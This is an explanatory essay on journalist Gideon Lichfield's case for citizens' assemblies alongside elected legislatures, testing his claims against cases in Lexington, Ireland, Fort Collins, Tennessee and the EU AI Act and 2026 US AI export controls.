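# Gideon Lichfield on citizens' assemblies and the democratic governance of technology

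## Who is Gideon Lichfield, and what is he proposing?

Gideon Lichfield is a London-born journalist who edited MIT Technology Review and then WIRED, two of the best-known technology magazines. Since 2024 he has written Futurepolis, a newsletter about how democratic government could work in this century. He belongs to a loose international movement for deliberative democracy, the view that public decisions should rest on informed discussion among citizens as well as on votes. People in the movement tend to favour citizens' assemblies, in which organisers choose a group by lottery to resemble the population, and the group hears evidence, discusses a set question and makes recommendations. In *The Lexington Experiment*, a Futurepolis column from April 2026, Lichfield admits that assemblies are the first thing he mentions when he has to explain "democratic innovation" to outsiders.

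Lichfield proposes that governments convene citizens' assemblies for specific questions, with different people each time, and that the recommendations inform an elected, full-time congress or parliament. He described the idea in 2025 on *How America holds it all together*, an episode of the venture capital firm Lux Capital's podcast Riskgaming. There he also distinguished himself from advocates who would have assemblies replace parliaments, a group he thinks may include the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore. The great government he imagines 30 or 40 years from now probably still has a Congress, courts and an executive. He wants assemblies beside them because he thinks institutions designed in the 18th century give citizens little part in decisions and cannot keep pace with technology. He also wants officeholders to commit, before the process starts, to taking its recommendations seriously.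 He left most of the design open. On the podcast, he did not say who should pick the questions or how often a legislature should call an assembly.

### How he came to it

Lichfield studied physics and philosophy, then reported for The Economist from Mexico City, Moscow, Jerusalem and New York, according to the Ash Center's *Gideon Lichfield*, his biography at the Harvard centre for democratic governance where he held a fellowship in 2025–26. While working in New York, he began to notice experiments in public participation. In a 2026 interview, That Business of Meaning's *Gideon Lichfield on Fairness & Storytelling*, he said he could not name the moment this began. But about 15 years earlier, his beat there was loose enough for him to focus it on technology and society, and through it he heard of participatory processes elsewhere in the world. He also went to a meeting of the Open Government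 Partnership, where people from different countries compared ways to make government more transparent and participatory. He came away asking what people would build if they were inventing democracy today, a question he still asks.

By August 2018 Lichfield was editor-in-chief of MIT Technology Review. In *Why the pessimists are winning, for now*, his introduction to an issue on technology and democracy, Lichfield (2018) noted that the magazine had put "Big Data Will Save Politics" on its cover in 2013. Five years later, after fake news, election hacking and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica (a consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns), technology looked as likely to destroy politics as to save it. Citing the opening essay by Zeynep Tufekci, he wrote that blaming technology for democracy's ills would be as much of a mistake as hailing it as a saviour had been.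 In his view, societies had made the turmoil themselves, and fixing it was not "solely, or even mainly, a technological challenge."

That letter contains the premise of his later work, that societies need to repair the way they govern themselves, though it doesn't mention citizens' assemblies. He ended it with two hopeful items, a report on an online platform in Taiwan whose design rules led users towards consensus, and a short story by the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder. Lichfield still talks about Taiwan, but with more reserve. On the Riskgaming podcast, he pointed out that only a small, internet-savvy part of the population uses the platform, which makes the results less representative. Choosing participants by lottery is one way to address that problem.

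The Brown Institute's *Rethinking Tech, Ethics, and Democracy with MIT Tech Review's Gideon Lichfield* reproduces the magazine's new mission statement from the same period. Under that statement, technology journalism should no longer merely explain but should help the people who make, use and regulate technology to "reach better decisions," a goal already halfway to advocacy. Lichfield went on to run WIRED, which he left in August 2023, according to Harvard Magazine's *Are Creators the Future of Democracy?*, and the next year he started Futurepolis. Tech Policy Press' *Gideon Lichfield* notes that he now also consults for pro-democracy organisations, media outlets and technology companies. He therefore works in this field as well as reporting on it.

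In *A Map of the Future of Governance*, a conference talk, Lichfield (2024) presented citizens' assemblies as one part of a movement that also includes work on government purchasing, disinformation and AI policy. He does not think assemblies are enough by themselves. He compared the movement with work on climate change, where somebody researching battery chemistry and somebody drafting a carbon tax both know that they are working on the same problem. People who reform procurement and people who run assemblies often do not know this about each other. He thinks their efforts depend on each other because citizens need a real say, reliable information to decide with, and a government with the state capacity (the staff, procedures and purchasing) to carry out what they decide.

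### How a citizens' assembly runs

One example is the first "civic assembly" in Lexington, Kentucky, which finished in March 2026. CivicLex, a local democracy organisation, ran it, and Lichfield visited the city for his column.

Someone first has to set the assembly's question. Lexington's assembly had two topics, city council members' pay and reform of the city charter. Residents complained that these were wonky and that housing or roads would have drawn more attention. Richard Young, who heads CivicLex, told Lichfield that the topics were deliberately narrow. Pay could only go up, go down or stay the same, yet the group still struggled to finish in time. Young thinks assemblies suit hard, fairly binary decisions but doubts that they suit broad policy questions.

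The lottery, or sortition, means choosing people for a public role by chance instead of by election or appointment. Organisers send invitations to people picked at random. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population on traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and socio-economic status, according to *Citizens' assemblies*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The second draw is needed because some kinds of people are more likely to accept than others.

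A hypothetical city wants 40 assembly members. It sends out 10,000 invitations and 400 people accept, with older and richer residents over-represented among them. A random draw from the 400 would over-represent those residents in the assembly too. Balancing gives each group seats in proportion to its share of the adult population, so people under 35, who make up 30% of adults, get 12 of the 40 seats.

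| Group | Share of adults | Volunteers | Expected seats, plain draw | Seats after balancing | Average chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 60 | 6 | 12 | 1 in 5 |
| 35 to 64 | 45% | 180 | 18 | 18 | 1 in 10 |
| 65 and over | 25% | 160 | 16 | 10 | 1 in 16 |
| Below median income | 50% | 140 | 14 | 20 | 1 in 7 |
| Above median income | 50% | 260 | 26 | 20 | 1 in 13 |

The same 40 people must meet both the age and income quotas. One way is to seat seven poorer and five richer people under 35, eight poorer and ten richer people from the middle age group, and five of each from the oldest. Many other combinations work, and the choice among them is random.

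Balancing corrects only for the traits on the list. In this city, 9,600 people did not accept the invitation. If the 400 who did are more interested in politics than their neighbours, the final 40 probably will be too, however closely their ages match the city's. The Institute for Government acknowledges that critics question whether assemblies can be representative. But Young said the lottery in Lexington brought in people whom CivicLex's usual events miss, including one who for years had left the house only for church, groceries and work. This is one organiser's impression of 36 people, but it is some evidence against the suspicion that only political hobbyists turn up.

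The members then learn about the subject from experts, interest groups and advocates, who present evidence and take questions. An advisory group with mixed views often oversees the material to keep it balanced. The members then discuss the subject in small groups and all together, with facilitators who are independent of whoever commissioned the assembly. Lexington's members questioned council members and legal experts and held a public meeting. On the last weekend they worked through proposals and counter-proposals in two long sessions.

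At the end the assembly votes or reaches a consensus. Lexington's produced three recommendations:

- Raise council pay from about $42,000 to $59,987 a year, the average local wage.
- Hold council members more accountable, for instance over attendance. At the time they had no duty to attend meetings, and the vice mayor told Lichfield that one member had missed an entire two-year term.
- Review the charter every eight years, through an independent commission that is itself picked by lottery.

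Last, officeholders respond, and they are usually free to say no. In Ireland, whose assemblies are widely cited, the government can reject a recommendation but has to give reasons. Lexington's council advanced the proposals, and voters approved all three charter amendments in November 2026, as Snyder (2026) reported in *Lexington voters OK increased council pay, accountability measures, more*. The city is now starting to carry them out, according to James (2026) in *Lexington's charter changes to be implemented over the coming year*.

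Lexington's assembly was small by international standards, closer to a typical citizens' jury than a typical citizens' assembly. Its 36 residents met for six sessions, according to the Henry Luce Foundation's *Rebooting Democracy*. The Institute for Government, using OECD data, counted 89 citizens' assemblies, which averaged 85 members, nine meeting days and a cost of about £758,000, though not every organiser reported costs. It counted another 231 "citizens' juries", which averaged 46 people, five days and about £84,000.

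### Town halls, polls and participatory budgets

Lichfield's case for assemblies rests partly on the flaws in the ways governments already hear from the public. One of these is the town hall, and his example is the rebuilding of the World Trade Center site after the attacks of September 11, 2001. New York first held traditional meetings, with a few officials on a stage and hundreds of people in the seats. Lichfield says these were a mess, because people grandstanded and there was no procedure for turning their ideas into an agreement. The city then brought in Carolyn Lukensmeyer, a veteran organiser of public deliberation, who invited 5,000 people to a convention centre, sat them at tables and led them through a structured process. They overwhelmingly rejected all six proposals for the site, and the city had to start again.

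The story supports the case for structured discussion but not for sortition, since Lichfield does not mention a lottery and 5,000 people is far more than any normal assembly. He also grants that town halls have one advantage, because politicians already understand them and accept them as part of the job.

Polls also use random samples, and much bigger ones. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points; for a random group of 85 it would be about 11 points, and for 36 about 16. A vote of 20 to 16 in Lexington is therefore not a reliable measure of the city's opinion. But a poll records the opinions people already have, often without any particular knowledge of the question, while an assembly is meant to show what a cross-section of them would recommend after several days of evidence and argument.

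Participatory budgeting lets residents decide how part of a public budget is spent. Lichfield's example is Seattle, where he recalled residents having a say over $25 million to $30 million, a small fraction of the city's budget, after the George Floyd protests. Its weakness is that anyone who turns up can usually take part. Laurence Pevsner, one of the Riskgaming hosts, argued that the people who turn up often hold more extreme views than the public and can steer money towards things most residents would never have voted for. Lichfield agreed, and said the same had been true of town halls throughout history. He thinks choosing members by lottery makes assemblies harder to capture, but added that a determined enough group could probably subvert them too.

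### Fairness and shared problem solving

In the That Business of Meaning interview, Lichfield defines democracy in two ways, by the outcome he wants from it and as a process. Asked for its point in one word, he says fairness: "It's the system where the bullies don't get to win." By fairness he means that everybody has basic rights, a chance to advance and some defence against abuse by the powerful, and that power changes hands often enough to stop anyone from hoarding it. He does not mean equal wealth. As a process, he says, democracy "just means shared problem solving." People who live in the same place and face a problem together, but disagree about plenty of things, need a procedure for settling on an answer and enough trust in that procedure to accept the result even if nobody likes it completely.

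Lichfield is consistent in wanting both elections and citizens' assemblies. Elections provide regular changes of power, and an assembly that meets for a month and dissolves cannot replace them. But an assembly is built for shared problem solving, which he finds missing from elections and parliaments. He does not show that this process leads to a fair outcome. A group can follow an excellent procedure and still settle on something unfair to people outside the room, and courts and rights would then have to protect them.

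He also hopes that taking part changes people. He borrows a scheme from his friend Jon Alexander, a writer and advocate of deliberative democracy, in which people were once subjects of kings, then became consumers who expect services from government, and could become citizens who feel responsible for making it work. He says Alexander is very sceptical that better services would restore trust, but Lichfield thinks people need both better services and participation.

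### Why he treats storytelling as part of the work

Even in a successful assembly, only a few dozen people find out how messy a decision is. Everyone else sees just the result, which in Lexington looked a lot like politicians getting a pay rise. Young conceded that many residents had not known the assembly was happening. He hoped that when people complained that "they" wanted to pay the council more, it would be clear that "they" were 36 randomly chosen residents. Lichfield calls getting that understanding across to the wider public "the tricky part." Asked what job he would design for himself in a city government, he first described a kind of official explainer, who would tell residents, bureaucrats and journalists what a democracy could look like and how their part of it fits.

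His larger worry is that people picture democracy as the unresponsive system they already have, so they do not know what else to demand. He researched this problem at Harvard, and in January 2026 he moderated a panel on it with the political theorist Danielle Allen. The Ash Center's *Making Democracy Interesting* lists the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson and the podcaster Baratunde Thurston among the speakers. In its invitation, Harvard Kennedy School (2026) acknowledged that dire warnings about democratic erosion had not, on their own, brought people back.

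Lichfield has long been interested in fiction. During a 2015 fellowship at the Data & Society Research Institute, he worked on using speculative fiction to popularise complex technological and social issues, and in 2021 he published *Make Shift*, an anthology of science fiction about life after the Covid-19 pandemic. His current fiction project is the Protopian Prize, a short-story contest run by the Public AI Network and Metagov, a group working on new forms of governance. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED, coined "protopian" to describe a future that improves in small steps and is neither perfect nor ruined. Lichfield describes himself as a co-judge with the novelist Ruthanna Emrys, and Metagov's *Seminar* (2026) names both as stewards of the contest.

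One of the two categories is for stories about public AI, meaning AI models, data and computing facilities built and run to serve the public rather than a private owner. The other, Democratic Futures, is for stories about collective self-government, and one of its suggested questions is very close to Lichfield's own: what would have to happen for society as a whole, rather than a few powerful players, to decide which technologies get developed? According to Karl Schroeder's *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like* (2026), each category offers $5,000 for a story of 500 to 6,000 words, and entries closed on July 31, 2026. Schroeder, whose story ended the 2018 issue, is now one of the judges. A Futurepolis headline listed in the newsletter directory Reletter (*Futurepolis*) also advertised publication in an MIT Press anthology.

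The best evidence that anyone needs such stories is a finding by the organisation Democracy 2076, which Emrys cites in Reactor's *Five Books About Futures Worth Fighting For* (2026). It found that democracy activists concentrate on what they want to prevent, cannot picture a plausible future to work towards, and find this disempowering. But activists already care about democracy, and it is less clear whether a short story would affect somebody who has given up on voting. Lichfield said in 2026 that he was not sure his own storytelling had had much success yet.

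## Why does he think elected institutions cannot keep up with technology?

Lichfield tends to present his criticisms of existing institutions together. In the interview with That Business of Meaning he made five, some much better supported than others. He argued that elections date from a time of slow communications and were meant for a small group of propertied men. Voting gives citizens a voice but no part in decisions. Laws take years to pass and then hardly change. Free-speech law assumes that information is scarce. The people who run the system gain from keeping it as it is.

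### Elections and delegation

Lichfield says the electoral system took shape "before we even had railways and the telegraph." Voters delegated decisions to a few people, who were supposed to be educated, fairly prosperous men, because involving a whole nation was impossible. The American founders associated the word "democracy" with mob rule and deliberately set up a republic. He describes modern democracy as a "kludge" of later additions. In *Reimagining Democracy* (Schneier on Security), the security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly calls representative government a "hack" to get around the technological limits of its time.

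The history is mostly right, but it contains two different reasons for having representatives. One was distance, which the internet has overcome. The other was James Madison's wish for a filter. He wrote in 1787 that a chosen body would "refine and enlarge the public views," and faster communication doesn't affect that argument. Most people also have no time to study every bill. Lichfield would keep an elected parliament, and a citizens' assembly is itself a form of delegation. In Lexington, 36 people did the work for a city of more than 300,000. So his complaint must be about how little everybody else does between elections, rather than about delegation itself.

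He is more convincing on that point. He wants democracy to be a daily experience instead of a ritual every few years. He says voting alone does little to make people feel like citizens, by which he means feeling that they have influence, share something with their neighbours and bear some responsibility. He overstates this a bit, since many Americans also vote on ballot measures and anyone can comment on a proposed federal regulation, but neither gives a citizen much of a part in working out the decision. A ballot measure is a yes-or-no vote on text someone else wrote. He recalled on Riskgaming that the fight over net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally) drew 12 or 14 million comments, most of them from bots.

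### Slow laws and the EU AI Act

Lichfield told Riskgaming that legislators pass a law after a lot of bargaining, and then it "just sits there for decades." The technology, he said, has probably changed before the law passes. His example is the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which was still in draft when generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) took off.

| Date | Step |
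|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 6, 2022 | National governments agree their position, with provisions on general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with rules for the models behind such systems |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
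| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices start to apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the rules for high-risk uses |

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by the risk of each use. Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that a system for screening job applicants, for example, could face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not. The model behind ChatGPT fits this scheme badly because it can do both jobs. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25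 computing operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Uuk says the story that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators is good but incomplete. The governments adopted their position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but they had been discussing general-purpose AI for months. Still, Lichfield is right that the text had to change. Europe took about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for general-purpose models, and the rules took another 20 months to apply.

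Lichfield was less accurate about how the Act would deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 he predicted an explosion of them and doubted that the Act had "any kind of conception" of their impact. Agents did arrive, and the Act has no chapter on them, but its criteria for systemic risk include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can also change the computing threshold without a new law, and must consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses.

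The Act also does not fit Lichfield's description of laws in general as "set in stone" in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Is Tech Too Fast to be Governed?* (2025). The Commission proposed changing it 15 months after it took effect, and the difficulty for companies trying to comply was that the law kept changing. In late 2026 the Act is in force but does not yet apply in full. Most rules for high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. The Commission's proposal would move them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

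A bigger problem with the example is that the EU's institutions are not from the 18th century. Europeans first elected the European Parliament directly in 1979, and it gained real power over legislation only in the 1990s. The Act took years largely because Parliament and a large majority of 27 governments had to agree on it. A new institution that needed the same agreement would probably be slow too.

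Some legal writers think slow lawmaking is a virtue. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the idea that rapid technological change requires rapid lawmaking. Courts can apply general laws on fraud or negligence to a new product without waiting for a statute about it. A Lawfare essay on AI companions argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that their mistakes outlast the technology. Its author wants laws of limited duration, which concedes part of Lichfield's point, because a law that expires can't stay in force for decades. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly laws should pass. Lichfield doesn't answer the good argument that a long procedure gives the people a law would hurt time to find out about it and object.

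His own remedy, borrowed from the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, is to write laws around broad principles, with less detail and "more latitude" for the agencies that enforce them. Two papers propose versions of this for the EU. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* would keep rights and liability in the main law and let technical thresholds change through secondary rules. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) would require lawmakers to revise the law when certain triggers are exceeded, such as a set number of reported incidents. Letting officials write more of the detail leaves elected legislators with less to decide. Lichfield admits this can feel undemocratic, and hopes citizens' assemblies could guide the regulators.

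### Experts, populists and "elected oligarchy"

He has a historical reason to worry about leaving more decisions to officials. On Riskgaming he drew on *Democracy and Truth* (2019), in which the historian Sophia Rosenfeld describes a tension between technical experts, who look for the best-informed policy, and popular politics, which is meant to establish what people want. A democracy needs both, but as Lichfield retells her argument, over the last few decades people came to believe that an unelected elite was making the decisions. They also saw politicians, especially progressives, siding with the experts, and populism was the backlash. If that is right, giving AI policy to a capable agency might increase resentment even if it improved the rules.

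*The New Logic of Democratic Politics* (Review of Democracy, 2021) gives a rather different account, in which technocrats and populists have a lot in common. Both think politics has a right answer, which technocrats find in evidence and populists in the will of the people. Party democracy, by contrast, is a clash of values and interests in which no side is simply correct. This complicates Lichfield's case for assemblies, which he likes because they replace the adversarial model with a search for common ground. An assembly hears experts and then speaks for the public, so it could combine the technocratic and populist approaches he wants to reconcile while leaving out open conflict between interests. Whether that matters depends on the question. In copyright law, for example, novelists and AI companies have conflicting interests that more evidence won't remove.

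In the That Business of Meaning interview, the host introduced the phrase "elected oligarchy", crediting DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. Lichfield was struck that it appeals across the political spectrum. He named Noam Chomsky, who has argued since the 1960s that corporate power captured political institutions, and Curtis Yarvin, a right-wing writer who would replace democracy with a monarch. Lichfield called their diagnoses essentially similar, but this overstates the similarity, because Chomsky blames business while Yarvin blames what he calls the "cathedral", mainly universities and the press. They agree on little except that voters are not in charge, so the phrase is a poor guide to what should change. Lichfield thinks it fits the US better than some European countries, because of the role of money in American politics and the country's more lightly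 regulated capitalism.

### Who gains from keeping the system

Lichfield says that politicians of every party have learned how to raise money, mobilise voters and manage the message, and that giving citizens a say in day-to-day government threatens their control. Some officials like the control that existing procedures give them, and some contractors profit from how government buys things. Mulgan (2026), in *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century*, describes the same problem in Britain, where the Labour politician Andy Burnham has to persuade MPs who won their seats without proportional representation to support it. Mulgan calls it a "near iron law" that those who benefit from a system are the last to accept reform.

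The rule can't be absolute, because parliaments elected by a minority of adults eventually gave the vote to the rest, usually under pressure. Lexington's council also advanced proposals that put new duties on its own members, though the same package raised their pay. Incentives explain why reform is slow and political buy-in is hard to get, but they don't show that the reform would work.

Lichfield is frustrated that so much of the US debate treats saving democracy as a matter of getting the Democratic Party back into power. He thinks this overlooks how much the Trump administration has dismantled and how useless the institutions had been becoming for at least two decades before. Campaign veterans he has met focus on voter registration, gerrymandering or open primaries, where they can measure results and where the funding is, and a citizens' assembly doesn't help them win anything. An essay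 by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security (2026) gives some support to his view that winning isn't enough, at least on AI. They observed that after elections with a massive shift towards the Democrats, voters were still split on which party would better control the technology, and that the Democrats had no compelling plan.

But election results matter to his own project too. He told Riskgaming that assemblies depend on a government that cares about them, and that the US did not have one at the federal level. An American who wants a national assembly might well need to start by changing the party in power.

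### Free speech and company power

Lichfield's claim about free speech is the weakest of the five. He says the law developed when information was sparse and expensive, partly to stop anyone from suppressing useful ideas. Now, he says, lies and "general slop" crowd those ideas out. He wants to rethink what free speech is for, not abolish it. But in US law, scarcity has been a reason for more regulation. In 1969 the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to air opposing views because frequencies were scarce, and in 1997 it declined to apply that reasoning to the internet. The older reason for protecting speech is distrust of officials who decide what people may say, and it applies however much information there is. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, applies a similar caution to AI. It is unclear whether model weights, the numbers that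 make up a trained model, count as speech, but Vagle wants free-speech protections in any system that licenses them.

Companies, as well as governments, decide what people may say. Lichfield told Riskgaming that if AI companies supply the infrastructure that businesses, governments and civil society all depend on, "they call the shots" about what gets built and what an AI may say. He considers this a governance problem because citizens and governments have then partly lost control of their own fates.

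Lichfield's February 2025 Futurepolis post, *So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI?*, argues that digital services become infrastructure before the government can react. With railways or electricity, private companies built first and served some places badly, and the government eventually saw that society needed the service and stepped in with subsidies, safety rules, break-ups or nationalisation. Digital services reach nearly everyone at once, they often start out free, and people can't agree on how dangerous they are. A general-purpose technology is also harder to regulate because it doesn't fail in obvious ways, as a bridge or a water supply does.

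The comparison between AI companies and governments seems strained for an ordinary user, because an AI company can't tax or imprison anyone and a person who dislikes one chatbot can open another. It fits much better for a hospital or a ministry that has built its procedures around one supplier's model, because leaving is expensive and the supplier can change the terms. Lichfield lists this kind of lock-in among his worries. Open models, which anyone can adapt, would weaken the big companies, but he points out that they don't make anybody use AI for the public good, which is why he is interested in public AI.

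### The export controls of June 2026

Executives can act faster than legislatures, but a recent American case, which is not one of Lichfield's examples, shows the legal limits on what they can do alone. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. As an analysis in Just Security explained, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such licensing without an existing statutory power or a new law from Congress.

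Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). The government withdrew the restriction a little under three weeks later, after the company promised extra safeguards. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), a former government lawyer's discussion of the case, uses the word "unprecedented" in its summary.

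So the US government can restrict a frontier model by letter and reverse itself within a month. If Lichfield's complaint were only about speed, this would answer it. The case also roughly matches his remedy of "less detail" and "more latitude", because Congress left the executive wide discretion over which technologies need a licence when it passed the main export-control statute in 2018.

The public has no part in this process. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary order had become involuntary preapproval in practice. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing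 System*, the administration reportedly finalised its framework for such models in early August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

In the administration's defense, a security threat may leave no time for consultation, and voters can punish a president they think got it wrong. But an emergency doesn't explain why the rules were still secret months later, and elections give citizens only one vote every few years on everything at once, which is what Lichfield complains about. The case therefore weakens his claim that government can't keep up with technology and strengthens his claim that citizens have no part in the decisions. It also complicates his picture of companies making those decisions, because the government overruled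 one of the strongest AI companies in a day, and the two then settled the terms on which everybody else got the models back.

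## Do the assemblies he cites support his case?

Lichfield's evidence that assemblies can give citizens a real part in decisions comes from a handful of cases, not all of them successes. In the That Business of Meaning interview he drew four conditions from Ireland and the other places where he thinks assemblies have worked:

- Everybody agrees that there is a thorny problem and that politicians are not solving it.
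- The politicians agree to take notice of the process, which is the political buy-in he keeps coming back to.
- The public knows about the process and understands what makes it better than the alternatives.
- The assembly reaches a consensus and the politicians adopt it, which shows others that the idea works.

He thinks assemblies need all four conditions to become an established practice. Several of his cases happened rather differently from how he describes them, which affects how well they support those conditions.

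### Ireland

Lichfield says Ireland used a citizens' assembly to decide on abortion and same-sex marriage. In fact, two different bodies considered these questions, and voters decided both, because only a referendum can change the Irish constitution.

The Constitutional Convention, which sat from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In April 2013, 79% of its members voted to recommend same-sex marriage, and in May 2015, 62% of voters approved it. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 had 99 citizens, a judge in the chair and no politicians. In April 2017, 87% of its members voted against keeping the constitution's near-total ban on abortion as it stood, and 64% backed abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

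Abortion supports Lichfield's case better than same-sex marriage does. Opinion polls already showed a majority for same-sex marriage before the Convention met, so the Convention mostly made it politically safer for the government to act. Politicians also held a third of its seats, which gave them a much greater stake in its work than anything he proposes would. On abortion, the main parties had avoided the issue for years, and the citizens' assembly recommended a more liberal law than most politicians expected. The referendum then showed that the assembly's views were fairly close to the public's.

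Lichfield also said that the Irish assembly convenes every year and is now "almost a branch of government". But parliament sets up each assembly separately, and none sat in 2019. Later ones covered gender equality, biodiversity, local government in Dublin and drug use, with much less impressive results than the two famous cases. Recommendations by the Convention or the assemblies have led to six referendums, and voters passed only three (marriage, abortion and the removal of blasphemy as an offence). On the same day that they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, a change the Convention had narrowly supported. The government also promised a referendum on votes at 16 and then dropped it.

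The other two defeats came in March 2024, after the assembly on gender equality. The government asked voters to widen the constitution's definition of the family and to replace its clause on women's duties in the home with one about care. Although the main parties supported both proposals, 68% voted against the first and 74% against the second. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support carers, but the government's weaker text said only that the state would "strive" to support them. Some people voted no because they wanted the stronger text, so the result was not simply a rejection of the assembly's work. But it shows that a government can take up an assembly's recommendations, campaign for them and still lose badly.

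### Tennessee, New York and Seattle

Lichfield uses Tennessee to show what happens without buy-in. After a shooting at the Covenant School in Nashville killed three children and three adults in March 2023, the organisation Starts With Us brought together 11 people with very different views on guns. Lichfield told Riskgaming that they included a firearms instructor who was a combat veteran, and a teacher who had lost several students to shootings. He called the group "a kind of mini citizens' assembly", though 11 people are too few to represent a state of seven million. The pro-gun members would not discuss gun control laws, so the group looked for agreement on safety and education.

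The group drafted eight proposals with help from experts, and from October 30 to late November 2023 any Tennessean could respond to them online, according to Convergence's *Tennesseans take back the agenda on guns in new citizen powered initiative* (2023). In January 2024 the members presented five final proposals at the State Capitol and asked for a bipartisan committee to take them further. Lichfield said that the organisers "didn't really lay any groundwork with legislators". This is a little unfair, because Starts With Us (2024) invited all 132 legislators and the governor to the unveiling, though the invitation didn't commit them to act on the proposals.

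That spring the legislature passed a package that expanded access to guns and let teachers carry them in school, as WNYC reported. Lichfield thinks one of the group's proposals was "half adopted" but doesn't say which. He may have meant gun safety lessons, which Tennessee made compulsory in schools in the same session, though that doesn't show the legislators got the idea from the group.

The public did change the plans in New York in 2002. Lichfield's account of the event at the Javits Center is right in outline, but the six plans for the World Trade Center site did not come from "different developers". One architecture firm, Beyer Blinder Belle, had led the work on all of them for the two public bodies in charge of the site. All six replaced the lost office space in full, and many of the roughly 4,500 participants objected to that. The planners dropped the six and held an international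 design competition. But the competition still called for a great deal of office space, and the main tower eventually built was not the winner's design. So the participants could stop a plan but had little say over what replaced it. The two public bodies had also helped sponsor the event, which made it hard for them to ignore.

Seattle used participatory budgeting, so its experience tests public participation in general and not sortition. Lichfield remembered the sum correctly, since the city eventually put about $27 million into it. He told Riskgaming that people had mixed feelings about the results. One problem was delay, as the protests took place in 2020 and residents did not vote on projects until late 2023. Only around 4,000 people took part, in a city of about 750,000.

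### Fort Collins and Lexington

Lichfield recently listed American deliberative processes and found one or perhaps two a year in cities between 2019 and 2024, then about half a dozen in 2026. Besides Lexington, he named Akron, which is discussing housing, and Connecticut, which is discussing property taxes. His count for 2026 is plausible and may be low. Culver City, California, convened 30 residents in May to examine its budget, and *Wisdom of the Crowds* (Ehsassi and Speidel, 2026) describes assemblies in Boulder and in Dayton, Ohio. The American numbers are small by European standards, as Germany alone held 58 assemblies in 2025.

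He said in the same interview that none of the recent American cases had yet shown whether politicians would adopt the results. But Fort Collins, Colorado, had already voted on its assembly's plan in November 2025, and that vote is some of the best American evidence for his case.

The dispute there was about 165 acres of public land, where Colorado State University's Hughes Stadium stood until 2018. In 2021 voters told the city to buy the land and keep it as public open space, but did not settle how it would be used. Some residents wanted a nature reserve and others wanted trails and sports. The council handed the question to 20 residents chosen by lottery, who spent 30 hours on it over two weekends. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes the design. The city paid members a small stipend and covered meals and childcare. A separate committee of 12 residents chose the members'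 background material. Anyone could watch the expert sessions, while the small groups met in private so that members could change their minds without an audience.

The assembly recommended a mix of uses, and the council supported it. Opponents then collected enough signatures for a rival ballot measure that would have made the whole site a natural area. The council put the assembly's plan on the same ballot, despite six formal protests recorded in the City of Fort Collins' *City Council Proceedings* (2025).

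| Measure | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2H, the assembly's mixed uses | 25,422 | 12,235 | 67.5% |
| 303, a natural area only | 17,040 | 20,397 | 45.5% |

These counts come from KUNC's *Northern Colorado's 2025 election results* (2025). Lukensmeyer, who ran the New York event and has promoted public deliberation for decades, goes too far in treating the vote as a referendum on deliberative democracy itself. According to CBS News, the plan included a possible bike park, a conservancy and land for Indigenous ceremonies, so voters had plenty of reasons to support it without having any opinion about lotteries. Unless a lot of people answered only one question, at least one voter in eight supported both measures. The vote does show that 20 residents found a plan two-thirds of voters could accept, after the council had failed for years to find one. It does not guarantee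 that the city will build everything in the plan, because the measure adopted only a "conceptual framework" for the site.

Lexington's assembly had a less dramatic subject but an equally clear result. Each of its three proposals won between 84% and 88% of the votes inside the assembly, according to lexingtonky.news' *Lexington’s First Civic Assembly Presents Charter Recommendations*, and the local government did not fund the assembly. In June, the council gave initial approval to putting the proposals on the ballot (James, 2026, *Should council members receive higher pay?*), and voters passed all three in November.

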